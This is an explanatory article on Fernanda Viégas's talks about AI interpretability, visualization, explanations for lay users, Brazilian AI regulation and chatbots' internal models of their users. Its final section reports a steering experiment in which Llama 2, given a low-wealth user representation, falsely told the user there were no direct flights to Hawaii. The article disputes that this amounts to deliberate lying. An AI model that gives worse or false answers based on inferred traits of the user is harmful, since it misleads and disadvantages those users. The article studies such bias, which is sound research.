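# Fernanda Viégas's public talks and interviews on understanding AI systems

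## Who Viégas is and why she uses visualization to explain neural networks

Fernanda Viégas (born 1971) is a Brazilian computer scientist and designer who works on data visualization and artificial intelligence. She is a professor of computer science at Harvard and a principal scientist at Google, where she co-founded PAIR (People + AI Research), a group that studies how people and AI systems work together. In her public talks and interviews, she argues that non-experts should be able to see what an AI system is doing, above all what a chatbot assumes about its user. She did much of the research behind this argument with Martin Wattenberg, a mathematician by training who is also a Harvard professor and co-founded PAIR with her.

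The AI systems Viégas explains are neural networks, which use a great many adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. A training procedure, not a person, tunes these numbers on examples. People can see the input and output, but the numbers in between look like noise to them, which is why they call neural networks black boxes. Interpretability research aims to work out what happens inside.

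### From graphic design to AI

Viégas came to this research from outside computer science. In *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, an interview on Google's blog, she says she spent three years in Brazil trying chemical engineering, linguistics and education before someone suggested the United States, where students can enrol without choosing a major. She took a degree in graphic design and art history at the University of Kansas, then a master's and a doctorate (2005) at the MIT Media Lab. At IBM she met Wattenberg. The two charted the edit histories of Wikipedia articles, helped create Many Eyes, a website where the public could make visualizations, and started a company in 2010, a few months before they joined Google. They also make art, including Wind Map (2012), which animates hourly wind forecasts for the United States. In *Inside the Black Box*, Weaver (2025) treats the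 map and their AI work as part of the same project of turning large, unwieldy data into something people can look at.

Her main appearances on AI were between 2020 and 2025. She and Wattenberg gave a keynote at the 2020 conference of RStudio, a statistics-software company now called Posit. On 13 May 2021 she gave the MIT Media Lab talk *Empowering End-Users through AI Transparency and Interpretability*, and on 29 October the pair gave the capstone talk at IEEE VIS, an academic conference on visualization. She testified before a commission of the Brazilian Senate on 12 May 2022 and gave a lecture for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) on 30 November. Her talk at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute on 8 November 2023 is the fullest statement of her argument. She and Wattenberg presented later versions at IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, on 25 October 2024, and at Harvard's Berkman Klein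 Center, which studies the internet and society, on 5 March 2025, the latest event listed on the center's *Fernanda Viégas* page.

### Completing a sentence

The Radcliffe talk began with Google's search box, which suggests endings for a half-typed query based on what other people have searched for. Viégas and Wattenberg built Web Seer, a tool that shows the suggestions for two openings side by side. In one comparison described in Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence*, "why doesn't he" and "why doesn't she" share the endings "call" and "like me", but "ask me out" ranks high for "he" and "leave" ranks high for "she". In Coconote's *Lecture Notes*, a machine transcript of the talk, Viégas then compares "is my daughter" with "is my son" and "is my wife" with "is my husband", and says the result is like "a punch in the gut". Seeing the lists together makes the pattern easier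 to see than typing each query into Google separately.

She uses the suggestions to introduce language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Her examples show why this task is not trivial. Completing "Cancun is located in the country of" requires some geography, or at least a memory of which words tend to appear together. Completing a sentence that adds a bonus of 12K to a salary of 120K requires some arithmetic. The model must also complete "Women are", which has no correct ending.

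Viégas told the Radcliffe audience that these systems are trained only to predict the next word. That is accurate for the first stage of training but incomplete for chatbots, which are language models trained further to converse. In that later stage, a company typically has people compare answers and adjusts the network toward the ones they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The omission matters for her argument because if chatbots were trained only on prediction, their prejudices could come only from the text they learned from. Harvard Magazine's account of the talk comes close to drawing that conclusion. In the second stage, however, the developer's choices can add, remove or hide prejudices. The following year's slides, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024), add "RLHF, etc." to the description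 of what such models learn.

Her second demonstration uses BERT, an early Google language model, and comes from Google PAIR's interactive article *What Have Language Models Learned?*. Adam Pearce wrote the article in July 2021 and thanked Viégas among others. BERT is trained a little differently from a chatbot. It learns to fill in words hidden at random in a sentence, using the words both before and after each gap. For each gap, it assigns a probability to each of more than 30,000 words and word fragments. After "To be or not to be, that is the", it gives "question" about 57% and the runners-up around 3% each.

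The tool reveals more when it compares two sentences that differ in one word. It plots each candidate word by how much more likely it is in one sentence than in the other. For "In Texas, they like to buy" and the same sentence about New York, cattle, land and oil appear toward the Texas end of the chart, and art, books and clothes toward the New York end. For "Jim worked as a" and "Jane worked as a", fisherman, cowboy, policeman and miner appear at Jim's end, and maid, mother, waitress and nurse at Jane's.

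Pearce is careful about how much to read into such a chart. Women do hold a larger share of the jobs that BERT links to feminine names, so the chart partly reflects real employment. BERT's predictions also reflect habits of writing. When asked for a birth year, for example, it favors 1800, 1900 and 2000 because round numbers are common in books. When Pearce charted the predicted difference between men's and women's jobs from 1908 to 2018, the gap shrank by about the same amount for every job, but in reality some occupations, such as accounting, went from mostly male to mostly female. He leaves open whether this mismatch comes from the training data, the size of the model or the coarseness of the method. The Jim and Jane chart is good evidence of what BERT associates with two names but poor evidence about the labor market. It also doesn't explain how BERT arrives at its numbers, because the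 tool, like Web Seer, displays only outputs.

### Vectors, directions, probes and steering

Viégas uses geometry to look inside a neural network, which handles everything as vectors, or lists of numbers. In the slides for *Data Visualization for Machine Learning*, her 2019 lecture to an MIT course, she takes a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit and lists the brightness of each pixel in turn. The resulting 784 numbers define one point in a space with 784 dimensions. Words can become points too, though the procedure is more complicated, and training tends to put related words near each other.

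At Radcliffe, someone asked Viégas what she was looking at when she looked inside a model. She compared it to sorting sticky notes. After a brainstorming session, people group their notes on a wall, and a note that belongs to three groups goes somewhere between them. A network does roughly this in a space with far more dimensions than a wall.

Both the positions of points and the directions between them carry meaning. The arrow from the point for Rome to the point for Italy runs roughly the same way as the arrows from Paris to France and from Brasília to Brazil, and it represents "capital of". A line through the space along which some concept increases is called a direction. Researchers noticed directions in word vectors around 2013, as an unplanned by-product of a method meant to put similar words together.

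In their RStudio keynote, Viégas and Wattenberg took the hundred nearest neighbors of the word "science" and arranged them along the direction from "man" to "woman". (The transcript that Posit publishes does not label the speakers, so its statements are attributed to both.) "Technical" was the most male word, while "religion", "stories" and "psychology" fell on the female side. The stereotype from the Jim and Jane example reappears here, but in the positions of words inside the system rather than in its output.

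A direction for something like wealth does not announce itself, so researchers have to find it. They do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers to test whether they carry a given piece of information. Viégas describes the usual kind as a flat plane that cuts the space in two, with examples of wealth on one side and examples of poverty on the other. In symbols, if h is the vector of internal numbers at some point in the network, the probe computes

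p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The researcher fits the weights w and the offset b on labeled examples. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability of "wealthy". The plane is the set of points where w · h + b equals zero, and the direction is w, which is perpendicular to the plane.

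Steering runs the other way. The researcher shifts the internal numbers along the direction while the network is running,

h′ = h + αw,

and lets it carry on from h′ to see how its answers change. The size of α sets how hard the push is. This is what Viégas means when she talks of "cranking" a direction up or down.

Suppose a toy network has two internal numbers instead of thousands, with h = (0.5, 0.5), and the probe has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. Then w · h = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the total is −0.3, and p is about 0.43, slightly on the "not wealthy" side. Steering with α = 2 changes h to h′ = (1.7, 2.1). Now w · h′ = 1.02 + 1.68 = 2.7, the total is 1.7, and p is about 0.85. This rise in p is guaranteed, because adding a positive multiple of w to h always raises w · h. Any discovery would have to come from what the network writes afterwards.

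One of the clearest uses of the two methods in the 2024 slides is a study of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Viégas, Wattenberg and their student Yida Chen wanted to know whether it merely reproduces correlations between pixels or builds some internal layout of the scene. They generated many images and used a separate network to estimate how far each pixel was from the imaginary camera. They then trained one probe per pixel to recover that distance, as a number rather than a yes or no, from the generator's internal values. The recovered maps showed depth. When they shifted the internal outline of the foreground, the foreground object in the finished picture moved with it. This steering result makes it hard to believe that the generator never used the depth information, a possibility the probes alone would have left open. Viégas and Wattenberg also use both methods to study what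 a chatbot assumes about its user.

### The argument for looking

None of this strictly requires a picture. Researchers can report a probe's accuracy as a single number, for example. Viégas's case for visualization rests on three premises, which she presents in different talks and never combines into one argument.

The internal data have too many dimensions to read. A digit has 784 and a sentence in the translation system described below has 1,024, while people, as she puts it, function in three. People therefore have to reduce the data before they can inspect them. An accuracy score also reduces the data, but so drastically that individual examples disappear, while a scatterplot can show thousands of them.

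Visualization also helps people find things that nobody thought to test for. In the RStudio keynote, she and Wattenberg demonstrate Facets, a PAIR tool that displays a whole set of training images at once. They loaded CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes that thousands of researchers use as a benchmark, and sorted it by how sure a model was of each picture's class. Among the pictures labeled "cat" that the model was certain were not cats, they spotted a frog that a person had mislabeled. Sorting by confidence had put it where someone would notice it. The capstone, which was about visualization in general rather than AI, shows the same interest in surprise. According to the abstract published by IEEE VIS (2021), the talk was about visualizations that work better than the field's rules predict, and it urged researchers to stay open to "surprising observations and happy accidents".

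Viégas also believes that visualization lets people who do not program examine data and models. In her abstract for NSF's *Harnessing the power of data visualization*, she describes helping a wider set of people to be curious and to reason about data. At RStudio, the pair presented the What-If Tool, which lets users test a model without writing code, and said that people should not need a doctorate in machine learning to ask questions about a model.

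The translation example brings the first two premises together. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster et al., 2016) describes a single network that translates between many languages; Viégas and Wattenberg were among its twelve authors. In the version that Viégas presents, the team trained the network on English paired with Japanese and on English paired with Korean. It could then translate between Japanese and Korean, a pair that had not been part of its training. To see whether the network kept each language in its own region of the space or put sentences with the same meaning together, the team plotted the internal points for sentences and their translations. The points grouped by meaning, whatever the language. Viégas's slide labels the result "Interlingua?", the word for a common code between languages. The question mark is appropriate because the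 grouping shows that the network represents translations similarly, but not that it translates by passing through a language-free meaning. The team also found that translations tended to be worse where sentences with the same meaning sat farther apart, which connects position in the space to translation quality, something one can measure without looking at the plot.

### What a flat picture can hide

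Viégas's argument also requires that the flattened picture preserve whatever the viewer reads from it. Often it does not, and she helped explain why. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) examines a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data on a page. The translation paper cites the article that introduced this method. Roughly, t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbors close together, and a setting called perplexity acts as a guess at how many neighbors each point has.

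They tested it on data whose true shape they knew. In one test they drew 500 random points in 100 dimensions, with no groups among them, yet at a perplexity of 2 the plot seemed to show "dramatic clusters". In another, one cluster was ten times as spread out as its neighbor, but the plot showed them at about the same size. In a third, they placed three clusters so that one pair was five times as far apart as another, but low perplexities made them look equidistant. A perplexity of 50 showed the distances correctly with 50 points in each cluster, but no value they tried worked with 200 points in each. They advise making several plots at different settings, and not reading meaning into the size of clusters or, without further evidence, into the gaps between them.

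By that standard, the main claim from the translation picture holds up fairly well, because t-SNE is best at preserving which sentences are neighbors. To support a claim about how far apart two languages lie, one would need to measure the distance in the original space.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, found that researchers continued to misuse t-SNE and UMAP after the 2016 guide. They reviewed 136 papers that use such projections, with t-SNE appearing in 75 and UMAP in 31. (UMAP is a newer method of the same family. Viégas and Wattenberg used it at RStudio and called these projections "amazing, but weird".) Researchers mostly used the methods properly, to find clusters, but they also used them to judge distances and densities, for which the methods are unsuited. In 44% of the papers, researchers gave no reason for their choice of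 method.

This is a problem for the idea that pictures make the subject accessible to everyone. The people in that review were researchers with peer-reviewed work, and they still misread the plots. Lay users are unlikely to do better without help. Viégas's NSF abstract describes visualizations as having "rhetorical power", but a software artefact can look as persuasive as a real finding. Lay users may still see pictures, but someone who knows the method has to check them first, so the audience depends on experts more than the slogan suggests.

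Probes avoid the flattening problem because they work on the full vector, but the direction they find depends on which inputs the researchers choose. Viégas explains that to find the direction for wealth, her team collects inputs associated with being rich, such as expensive cars or gifts, and others associated with being poor. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on TalkTuner, Viégas and Wattenberg's prototype dashboard, objected that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. Steering partly answers this objection by testing whether the direction affects what the network does. But a strong push may put the network into a state that no ordinary conversation would produce, and its behavior there is weak evidence of how it normally computes. TalkTuner shows the user a few probe readings and no map, so only the problem with probes applies to it.

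## Explaining AI to people who are not experts

Viégas argued that lay users need another kind of explanation if they cannot read a researcher's plot without help. She made this argument on 12 May 2022 in video testimony to a commission of jurists that was helping the Brazilian Senate combine three earlier AI bills into one. The official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), includes her talk and the debate that followed. The bill that grew out of the commission's work, PL 2338/2023, has passed the Senate and is before the Chamber of Deputies with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that Congress had put off the vote until after the 2026 elections. The bill was still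 in the Chamber when Caldero (2026) described it on 5 November in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*.

### Three audiences

Viégas told the jurists that people want explanations of AI for different reasons. Programmers want to fix faults and trace the causes of errors and biases. Users need enough information to make good decisions, and a consumer who wants to contest a decision first needs some explanation of it. She therefore places audiences along a spectrum, according to how far they are from the technology, rather than trying to explain machine learning in general.

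Viégas described a spectrum of users. Machine-learning experts, at one end, can work with technical and mathematical concepts. Professionals who use AI in their jobs, such as doctors, lawyers, journalists and farmers, are in the middle and need explanations in the concepts of their own field. Lay users, including consumers, travelers and children, are at the other end. Some of them may not care that a product uses machine learning, she said, but its makers still owe them respect and a degree of transparency. Lay users need explanations in everyday concepts, because a screen full of numbers and probabilities will probably mean nothing to them. She later proposed the chatbot dashboard as an explanation for these users.

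A slide in *Atributos do design sócio-técnico de confiabilidade da IA*, the deck Viégas showed the commission, has the note "today, most of the work happens here" beside the experts. This did not surprise her, because the technology was new and the experts were still trying to understand it themselves. She gave no count to support the remark. She also used the What-If Tool as an example from the experts' end of the spectrum, although it requires no programming, which suggests that removing the need to code is not enough to make a tool explain AI to lay users.

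### The fare forecast that nobody trusted

Her example for lay users was Google Flights, a search engine for air fares. She said the team behind it had a highly accurate model for predicting prices. For someone looking for a flight from São Paulo to Paris, it could predict that the fare was about to rise and recommend buying today. But users had "zero" trust in these forecasts, and nobody acted on them.

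The team first tried a simple instruction, "Today is a good day to buy your ticket." Users took it for a sales pitch, and Viégas pointed out that it explained nothing. The team then tried the other extreme, which she calls radical transparency, and told users that prices were unlikely to fall and had a 75% chance of rising by $17 in the next five days. People did not understand all the numbers, and they found the message stressful because they did not know what to do if they were not ready to buy.

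The third version showed the range of prices for the route, marked today's fare on it and described that fare as "typical", with a graph of past prices below. According to Viégas, people began to use the feature a lot and to trust it. She credited the team's conversations with users, the context around the numbers and the absence of jargon. Her slides list probabilities and confidence levels among the things that do not work.

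The team arrived at this version with the help of PAIR's People + AI Guidebook, a set of guidelines for people who design AI products. More than 150 people across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed to it. In her interview with Google, Viégas says that the designers used the guidebook to argue for explainability in discussions with the engineers.

The successful version explains fares rather than the forecast. Knowing that today's price is typical doesn't tell a user how the model works or why it predicts a rise, and a typical price may be about to jump. Viégas imagined a user who sees an upward trend in the graph and decides to buy. That user is making their own forecast from past prices, probably a worse one than the model's. The redesign still seems to include the model's forecast. A label on her slide of the finished screen reads "probability of change", and in the Google interview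 she says the feature notifies people when prices may go up or won't get any lower.

Her advice against probabilities is also broader than this case supports. The failed message put a percentage, a sum of money and a deadline in one sentence, and lay people cope with percentages in weather forecasts every day. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the guidebook, treats how to show a prediction's confidence as a design question.

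Viégas gave the commission no figures for the model's accuracy or for how many people used the feature. Heavier use would not show better understanding anyway, since people may have found the new page less stressful. To measure understanding, the team would have had to test whether users made better decisions or noticed when a forecast was wrong.

Google later gave travelers a good reason to rely on its fare forecasts without understanding the model. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was introducing a price guarantee alongside the labels that told users whether a fare was low, typical or high by historical standards. On its help page, Google describes a pilot program in which it watches selected fares until the first flight departs and pays the difference if the price drops, so Google bears the cost of a wrong forecast.

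### Pathologists and the search for similar tissue

Viégas's example for professionals was pathologists, doctors who examine tissue for cancer and grade its severity. She told the jurists that Google Health had a highly accurate model, but the doctors did not trust it. A doctor who was told that an image had a 91.27% chance of showing cancer would answer "So what?" and ask how the system had reached that conclusion. Her team then asked the doctors what mattered to them in a diagnosis. They named features such as fused glands and the amount of stroma, the supporting tissue around the glands. The doctors wanted to see tissue from past patients that looked like their own patient's but had, say, more fused glands.

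The published study, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), differs from this story. Cai, Reif and nine colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built a search tool called SMILY rather than testing a model that diagnoses cancer. A pathologist gives SMILY an image, and it finds similar images from past patients and shows their diagnoses.

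SMILY uses a neural network to turn each image into a vector of 128 numbers, then looks for the images whose vectors lie closest to that of the pathologist's image, q. To let doctors search by medical concept, the team trained a probe for each concept on 100 images that two pathologists had labeled, and so found a direction V for it. When a doctor moves the slider for fused glands to +0.5, SMILY computes

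q′ = q + 0.5V

and returns the images closest to q′ instead. The network itself stays the same. About 20 labeled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set. Doctors could also crop the image to the part that interested them, or pick out good results and ask for more like them.

The geometry did not always match what the doctors meant by a concept. When they moved the slider away from fused glands, they expected unfused glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands. The team fixed this by training the direction against examples of the opposite concept. Separately, pathologists rated how strongly the chosen concept appeared in the results, without knowing which results came from the sliders. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the sliders and 2.6 without them.

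In the main study, twelve pathologists with 1 to 20 years of experience each assessed six prostate images. Cai and colleagues chose images that pathologists had already disagreed about. The participants used SMILY for three images and a conventional search, which only listed similar images, for the other three. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale, and all the differences are statistically significant.

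| Measure | SMILY | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All twelve participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". But with it, their diagnoses were not significantly more or less accurate (p = 0.55), and they were no more confident in those diagnoses. With only 36 diagnoses for each tool, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

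Viégas told the commission that the tool helped doctors calibrate their trust, so that they relied on the system neither too much nor too little. This aim recurs in her work. MIT Media Lab's abstract for her 2021 talk refers to "the correct level of trust", and Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook* describes calibrated trust as a theme of the guidebook's second edition. However, the pathology study did not measure whether doctors' trust was well calibrated, which would mean following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. The ratings show only that trust went up, which would be a bad result if the doctors already trusted the search enough. The largest increase was in how benevolent the system seemed, which has little to do with whether its results are correct.

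The doctors' behavior during the study gives her claim some support. When SMILY returned something surprising, they often could not tell whether the algorithm had made a mistake or they had missed something themselves. Some cut out the feature they suspected of misleading the search and ran it again, which is a sensible way to learn when to rely on a tool. But doctors can also use the sliders to keep searching until the results agree with a diagnosis they already favor. Cai and colleagues warn about this confirmation bias, and one participant worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search.

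Both of Viégas's success stories are about systems from Google, her employer. A published study supports the pathology case, but the only evidence for the Google Flights case is her own account.

### Black boxes and documentation

Viégas also told the jurists that machine learning is not a complete black box, though it is a very complicated one. Researchers can probe these systems and sometimes explain a single decision, she said, but they cannot yet explain a whole system in general. At a Radcliffe symposium in October 2021, she had given the example of a system for diagnosing retinal disease that turned out to be able to predict patients' cardiovascular risk factors as well, though physicians did not understand how. Choi and Guerra reported the example in *AI Experts Discuss the Relationship Between AI and its Users*.

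Viégas argues that total transparency is not the solution and does not help even experts. If it did, the people who build these systems would already understand everything about them. Access to a system is therefore not enough to understand it, but it may still be necessary. Outside researchers need access to a network's internals to probe it, and TalkTuner itself runs on an open model. A court or regulator may also need details that no consumer would want to read.

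In her prepared talk, Viégas said that regulation could help a great deal by getting developers to document their datasets and models. Developers reuse both from one project to the next, usually with almost no record of their biases and limitations, so errors can spread and grow. Her example was Google's model cards, a flexible format for recording where a model comes from, what it is for, how its developers evaluated it and what its limitations are.

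This recommendation does little directly for the lay users Viégas is most concerned about. Nina da Hora, a computer scientist on the same panel, supported model cards but said that people outside the field would not understand them. She described a user who reads in an advertisement that face recognition is safer than a password, and then cannot open the tool because it does not recognize her. A model card would not help that user get in, but it might help her indirectly if a journalist or regulator learned from it that the developers had never tested the system on faces like hers.

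### The panel's objections

Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, a law professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas in São Paulo, agreed with Viégas that documentation should be central, but he wanted the law to require it. He did not think self-regulation would be enough, because he saw no pressure strong enough to make firms across the market spend heavily on preventing unfair decisions. Start-ups in particular had reasons to put the money into improving their products. He called for a regulator, preferably a public one, to set standards for judging risk and declare some risks unacceptable.

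He also saw trade secrecy as an obstacle. He said companies put up little resistance to disclosing what data goes into a system, but disclosing how it draws conclusions from that data is more contentious because they can treat this as a secret. He considered requiring companies to give the regulator everything in confidence, but thought a leak would do too much damage. He preferred that they submit a general description of the system and a detailed account of what they had done to prevent unfair results. Unlike a public model card, these reports would have restricted circulation. People who believed a system had treated them unfairly could use the reports in a legal dispute, but could not look them up beforehand.

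Rodolfo Avelino, a professor at the São Paulo college Insper, said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google accounted for more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that smaller businesses would become "hostages" to such companies' products as they increasingly sold AI as a service. Better explanations cannot solve this problem, because they are most useful to customers who can switch suppliers. Avelino wanted an assessment of sensitive systems before they were used, clear rules for public purchasing and support for Brazilian suppliers. The Chamber has since finished voting on a separate bill about competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

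In the closing debate, the moderator, Juliano Maranhão, asked whether a law should prescribe governance measures and in how much detail. Viégas agreed with everything the others had said and proposed two incentives. The first was for companies to share how they had tried to fix problems in their systems, including what had not worked. The second was for participatory methods that bring in people without technical backgrounds, since, as da Hora had argued, technology alone would not solve most of these problems.

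Every speaker had only a few minutes, but Viégas did not address the hardest points. A company can decline an incentive, which is the weakness Pacheco da Silva saw in self-regulation. She also did not respond to Avelino's point about market power, although her employer was one of the three companies he had named.

### What "democratizing AI" means

Profiles and speaker biographies often say that Viégas wants to democratize AI. This can mean helping people understand AI, helping them use it and build with it, or giving them a say in how others make and govern it. A person can have one of these without the others, since someone can build an app on a model they do not understand, or understand a system well but have no way to refuse it.

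Viégas herself uses "democratize" to talk about use in Reeve's *Googler Fernanda Viégas Designs Human-Centered AI for Everyone*, a profile on a Google site. She says she is studying how to "democratize the power and the possibilities of machine learning", and gives the example of TensorFlow.js, a library her team had just released so that web developers could run machine learning in a browser. In the same profile she praises visualization for letting people grasp statistical ideas without a doctorate in statistics, which is closer to the first meaning, understanding. Most of her Senate testimony is also about understanding.

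According to the abstract for her Media Lab talk, explanations can also "help put people in control" of machine-learning systems, and at the Radcliffe symposium she said that "we should be controlling them". In the pathology study, this control meant that doctors could steer a search, but it gave them no say over whether their hospital should buy the tool or what its makers could do with patients' images.

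On the third meaning, Viégas told the Radcliffe audience that developers whose technology will affect a community must include its perspective during development, not only afterwards. She also called for participatory methods in the closing debate. Her view therefore includes having a say, but as consultation, in which developers listen to the people affected and then make the decision. She does not say what should happen if those people do not want the system.

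Bianca Kremer, a law professor who testified that afternoon, put this question to the commission. Her example was Projeto Hórus, a system that Microsoft began testing in the Argentine province of Salta in 2015 and later brought to Brazil. It was supposed to predict, five or six years ahead, which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. The Brazilian trial drew on records from social programs, so it singled out poor girls and ignored the boys and men involved. Kremer said people should ask whether such a system ought to exist before trying to correct its biases. A clearer explanation of its predictions could inform that decision, but the girls and their families would still need some power to make it.

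## What chatbots assume about their users

In her 2023 Radcliffe talk, Viégas said that a chatbot can pick up signs of people's gender, age or wealth from what they type, so it can sort them without the official records that Projeto Hórus used to sort girls. She argues that the chatbot forms an internal representation of the person, called the user model, and that this changes its answers. People cannot see this, so a chatbot may mislead them or treat them worse than others without their knowing. Viégas and Wattenberg had proposed the idea in May 2023 in *The System Model and the User Model*, an essay they described as speculative.

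### A suit, then a dress

In 2023 Viégas tested ChatGPT's Portuguese by asking what she should wear to a formal dinner. Weaver reports that it suggested a suit and addressed her as a man. According to The Harvard Crimson, when she mentioned a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman without acknowledging the switch. She asked her audience, "Was there an internal model of the user's gender or not?"

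The exchange alone is not enough to answer her question. The Portuguese word for "you", *você*, does not change with gender, but adjectives that describe a person usually take a masculine or feminine ending, so the chatbot often has to pick one. Speakers also use the masculine when they don't know someone's gender, so the first endings may not have reflected any guess about her. The suit is better evidence, because grammar did not require it. The later switch could come from a simple association between "dress" and feminine endings. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) concede that the switch is "hardly surprising" and doubtless reflects the statistics of the training data. Their interpretation of it as a sign of a user model depends on the assumption that networks contain such models.

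There are signs of a masculine default in English too. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a gender probe copied from the Harvard lab's design. The probe gives a neutral message a 0.94 probability of "male", "dad of three" 0.996 and "mum of three" 0.50. The totals that the function σ converts into these probabilities are about 2.75, 5.5 and 0. The two phrases therefore shift the total by about 2.75 in opposite directions, which for "mum of three" is only enough to cancel the default. That default might come from the chatbot or from the offset b that the researcher fitted to the probe's training examples.

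### Surface statistics or a model of the world

Viégas presented her question as part of a heated dispute among computer scientists. One camp holds that language models only memorize and recombine patterns in text, or "surface statistics". She mentioned *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, which gave this camp its slogan. The other camp holds that learning to predict text leads a network to form internal models of what the text is about. On this view, in words quoted by The Harvard Crimson, such systems can "glimpse something about the structure of the world".

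Her lab's best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes on the model's internal numbers and could read off which squares were black, white or empty. When they changed a disc in this internal board, the model's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the altered board, which would not happen if it had only memorized sequences of moves.

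Later work has both supported and narrowed this result. Li's successful probes were small neural networks, which raised the worry that they might be computing part of the board themselves. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg found that simple linear probes could read the board if the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Keyon Vafa and colleagues were more skeptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). When they adapted Othello models to new tasks, the models tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This suggests that such a network may keep only as much of the board as it needs for prediction.

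Othello is also an easier case than a conversation, because the moves determine the state of the board exactly, while a person's messages only hint at their income. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that the world-model view is controversial and call the opposite view "certainly plausible". They say their proposal doesn't need the strongest version of the world-model view, because a network could combine some interpretable models with a mass of memorized statistics. The argument about chatbots therefore depends on whether this particular representation exists and affects answers.

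### The car experiment

The lab had GPT-4 play users of different backgrounds and trained probes on another chatbot's internal numbers from those conversations to find that chatbot's model of the user. In their 2024 slides, Viégas and Wattenberg report that a probe distinguished upper from lower socioeconomic status with 97% accuracy.

That number is hard to interpret on its own. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that researchers should compare every probe with a "floor", the accuracy they could get by predicting the same thing from simple features of the input, without the network. Garg revisited four influential probing studies, including one on how language models represent their users' demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up against a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others. If someone keeps mentioning their yacht, for example,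 a probe can find "wealthy" in the network's numbers just because those numbers encode the word "yacht", so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a chatbot has a model of its user.

Viégas raised this problem herself at Radcliffe. The probe classed someone who wrote "I own a Rolls-Royce" as wealthy, but it might have been responding to the brand rather than the owner. Her team therefore took a list of car brands, ordered by average price from Kia to Rolls-Royce, and put each brand into three sentences. They read the probe's output without steering the network.

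| Sentence | If the probe tracks only the brand | If it tracks the user | Reading as the price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a … car" | Rises | Rises | Rose |
| "George told me his friend has a … car" | Rises | Stays flat | Stayed flat |
| "My dad has a … car" | Rises | Rises, perhaps less | Rose |

The flat line for George's friend is the strongest evidence against mere word association, because the brands were identical and only the owner had changed. In the sentence about the father's car, the user owns nothing, so a rule that matched only "I have" would miss it, but a parent's wealth is a reasonable clue to a child's. According to the Coconote transcript, Viégas remarked that the user still did not come out as rich as the father.

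This is better evidence for a user model than the 97%, because Garg's objection is about what the words reveal, and here the revealing word stays the same. But it does not rule out every shallow explanation. The sentence about George is longer and puts more words between the user and the car. The network might give a brand more weight when it appears close to "I" or "my". Sentences such as "my neighbor has a Rolls-Royce" or "I washed a Rolls-Royce" would help show whether closeness or ownership matters.

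The experiment is also thinly documented. Viégas and Wattenberg showed it again in the 2024 slides, but it does not appear in the lab's paper on TalkTuner, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2024), or on the poster for the follow-up study, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It deserves a proper write-up that covers more wordings and more than one chatbot.

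### No direct flights to Hawaii

Even if a chatbot has a user model, its answers might not depend on it. The slides split the claim into two steps. If x is the user's message, u the user model and y the answer, then

u = g(x) and y = h(u, x).

The second formula includes x because the user's words can also affect the answer directly. The car experiment is about g. To test h, a graduate student in the lab asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for the best way to get from Boston to Hawaii. The student kept the question the same and changed the model's internal representation of the user's wealth.

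At the middle setting, Llama 2's answer was that plenty of airlines offered direct or connecting flights. At the low setting, the poorer user got the answer that there were no direct flights, which was false because Hawaiian Airlines had launched a nonstop service from Boston to Honolulu in 2019. At the high setting, according to the Coconote transcript, the answer suggested private jets and helicopters. (Harvard Magazine attributes the mention of direct flights to the high setting, but it appears at the middle setting in both the slides and the transcript.) The lab published the Hawaii result in its TalkTuner paper.

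Harvard Magazine says that the model "lied", and Viégas said the same in the talk, but this claim goes beyond what the experiment shows. The middle setting shows that Llama 2 could produce the right answer, but not that the network still had that answer available at the low setting and held it back.

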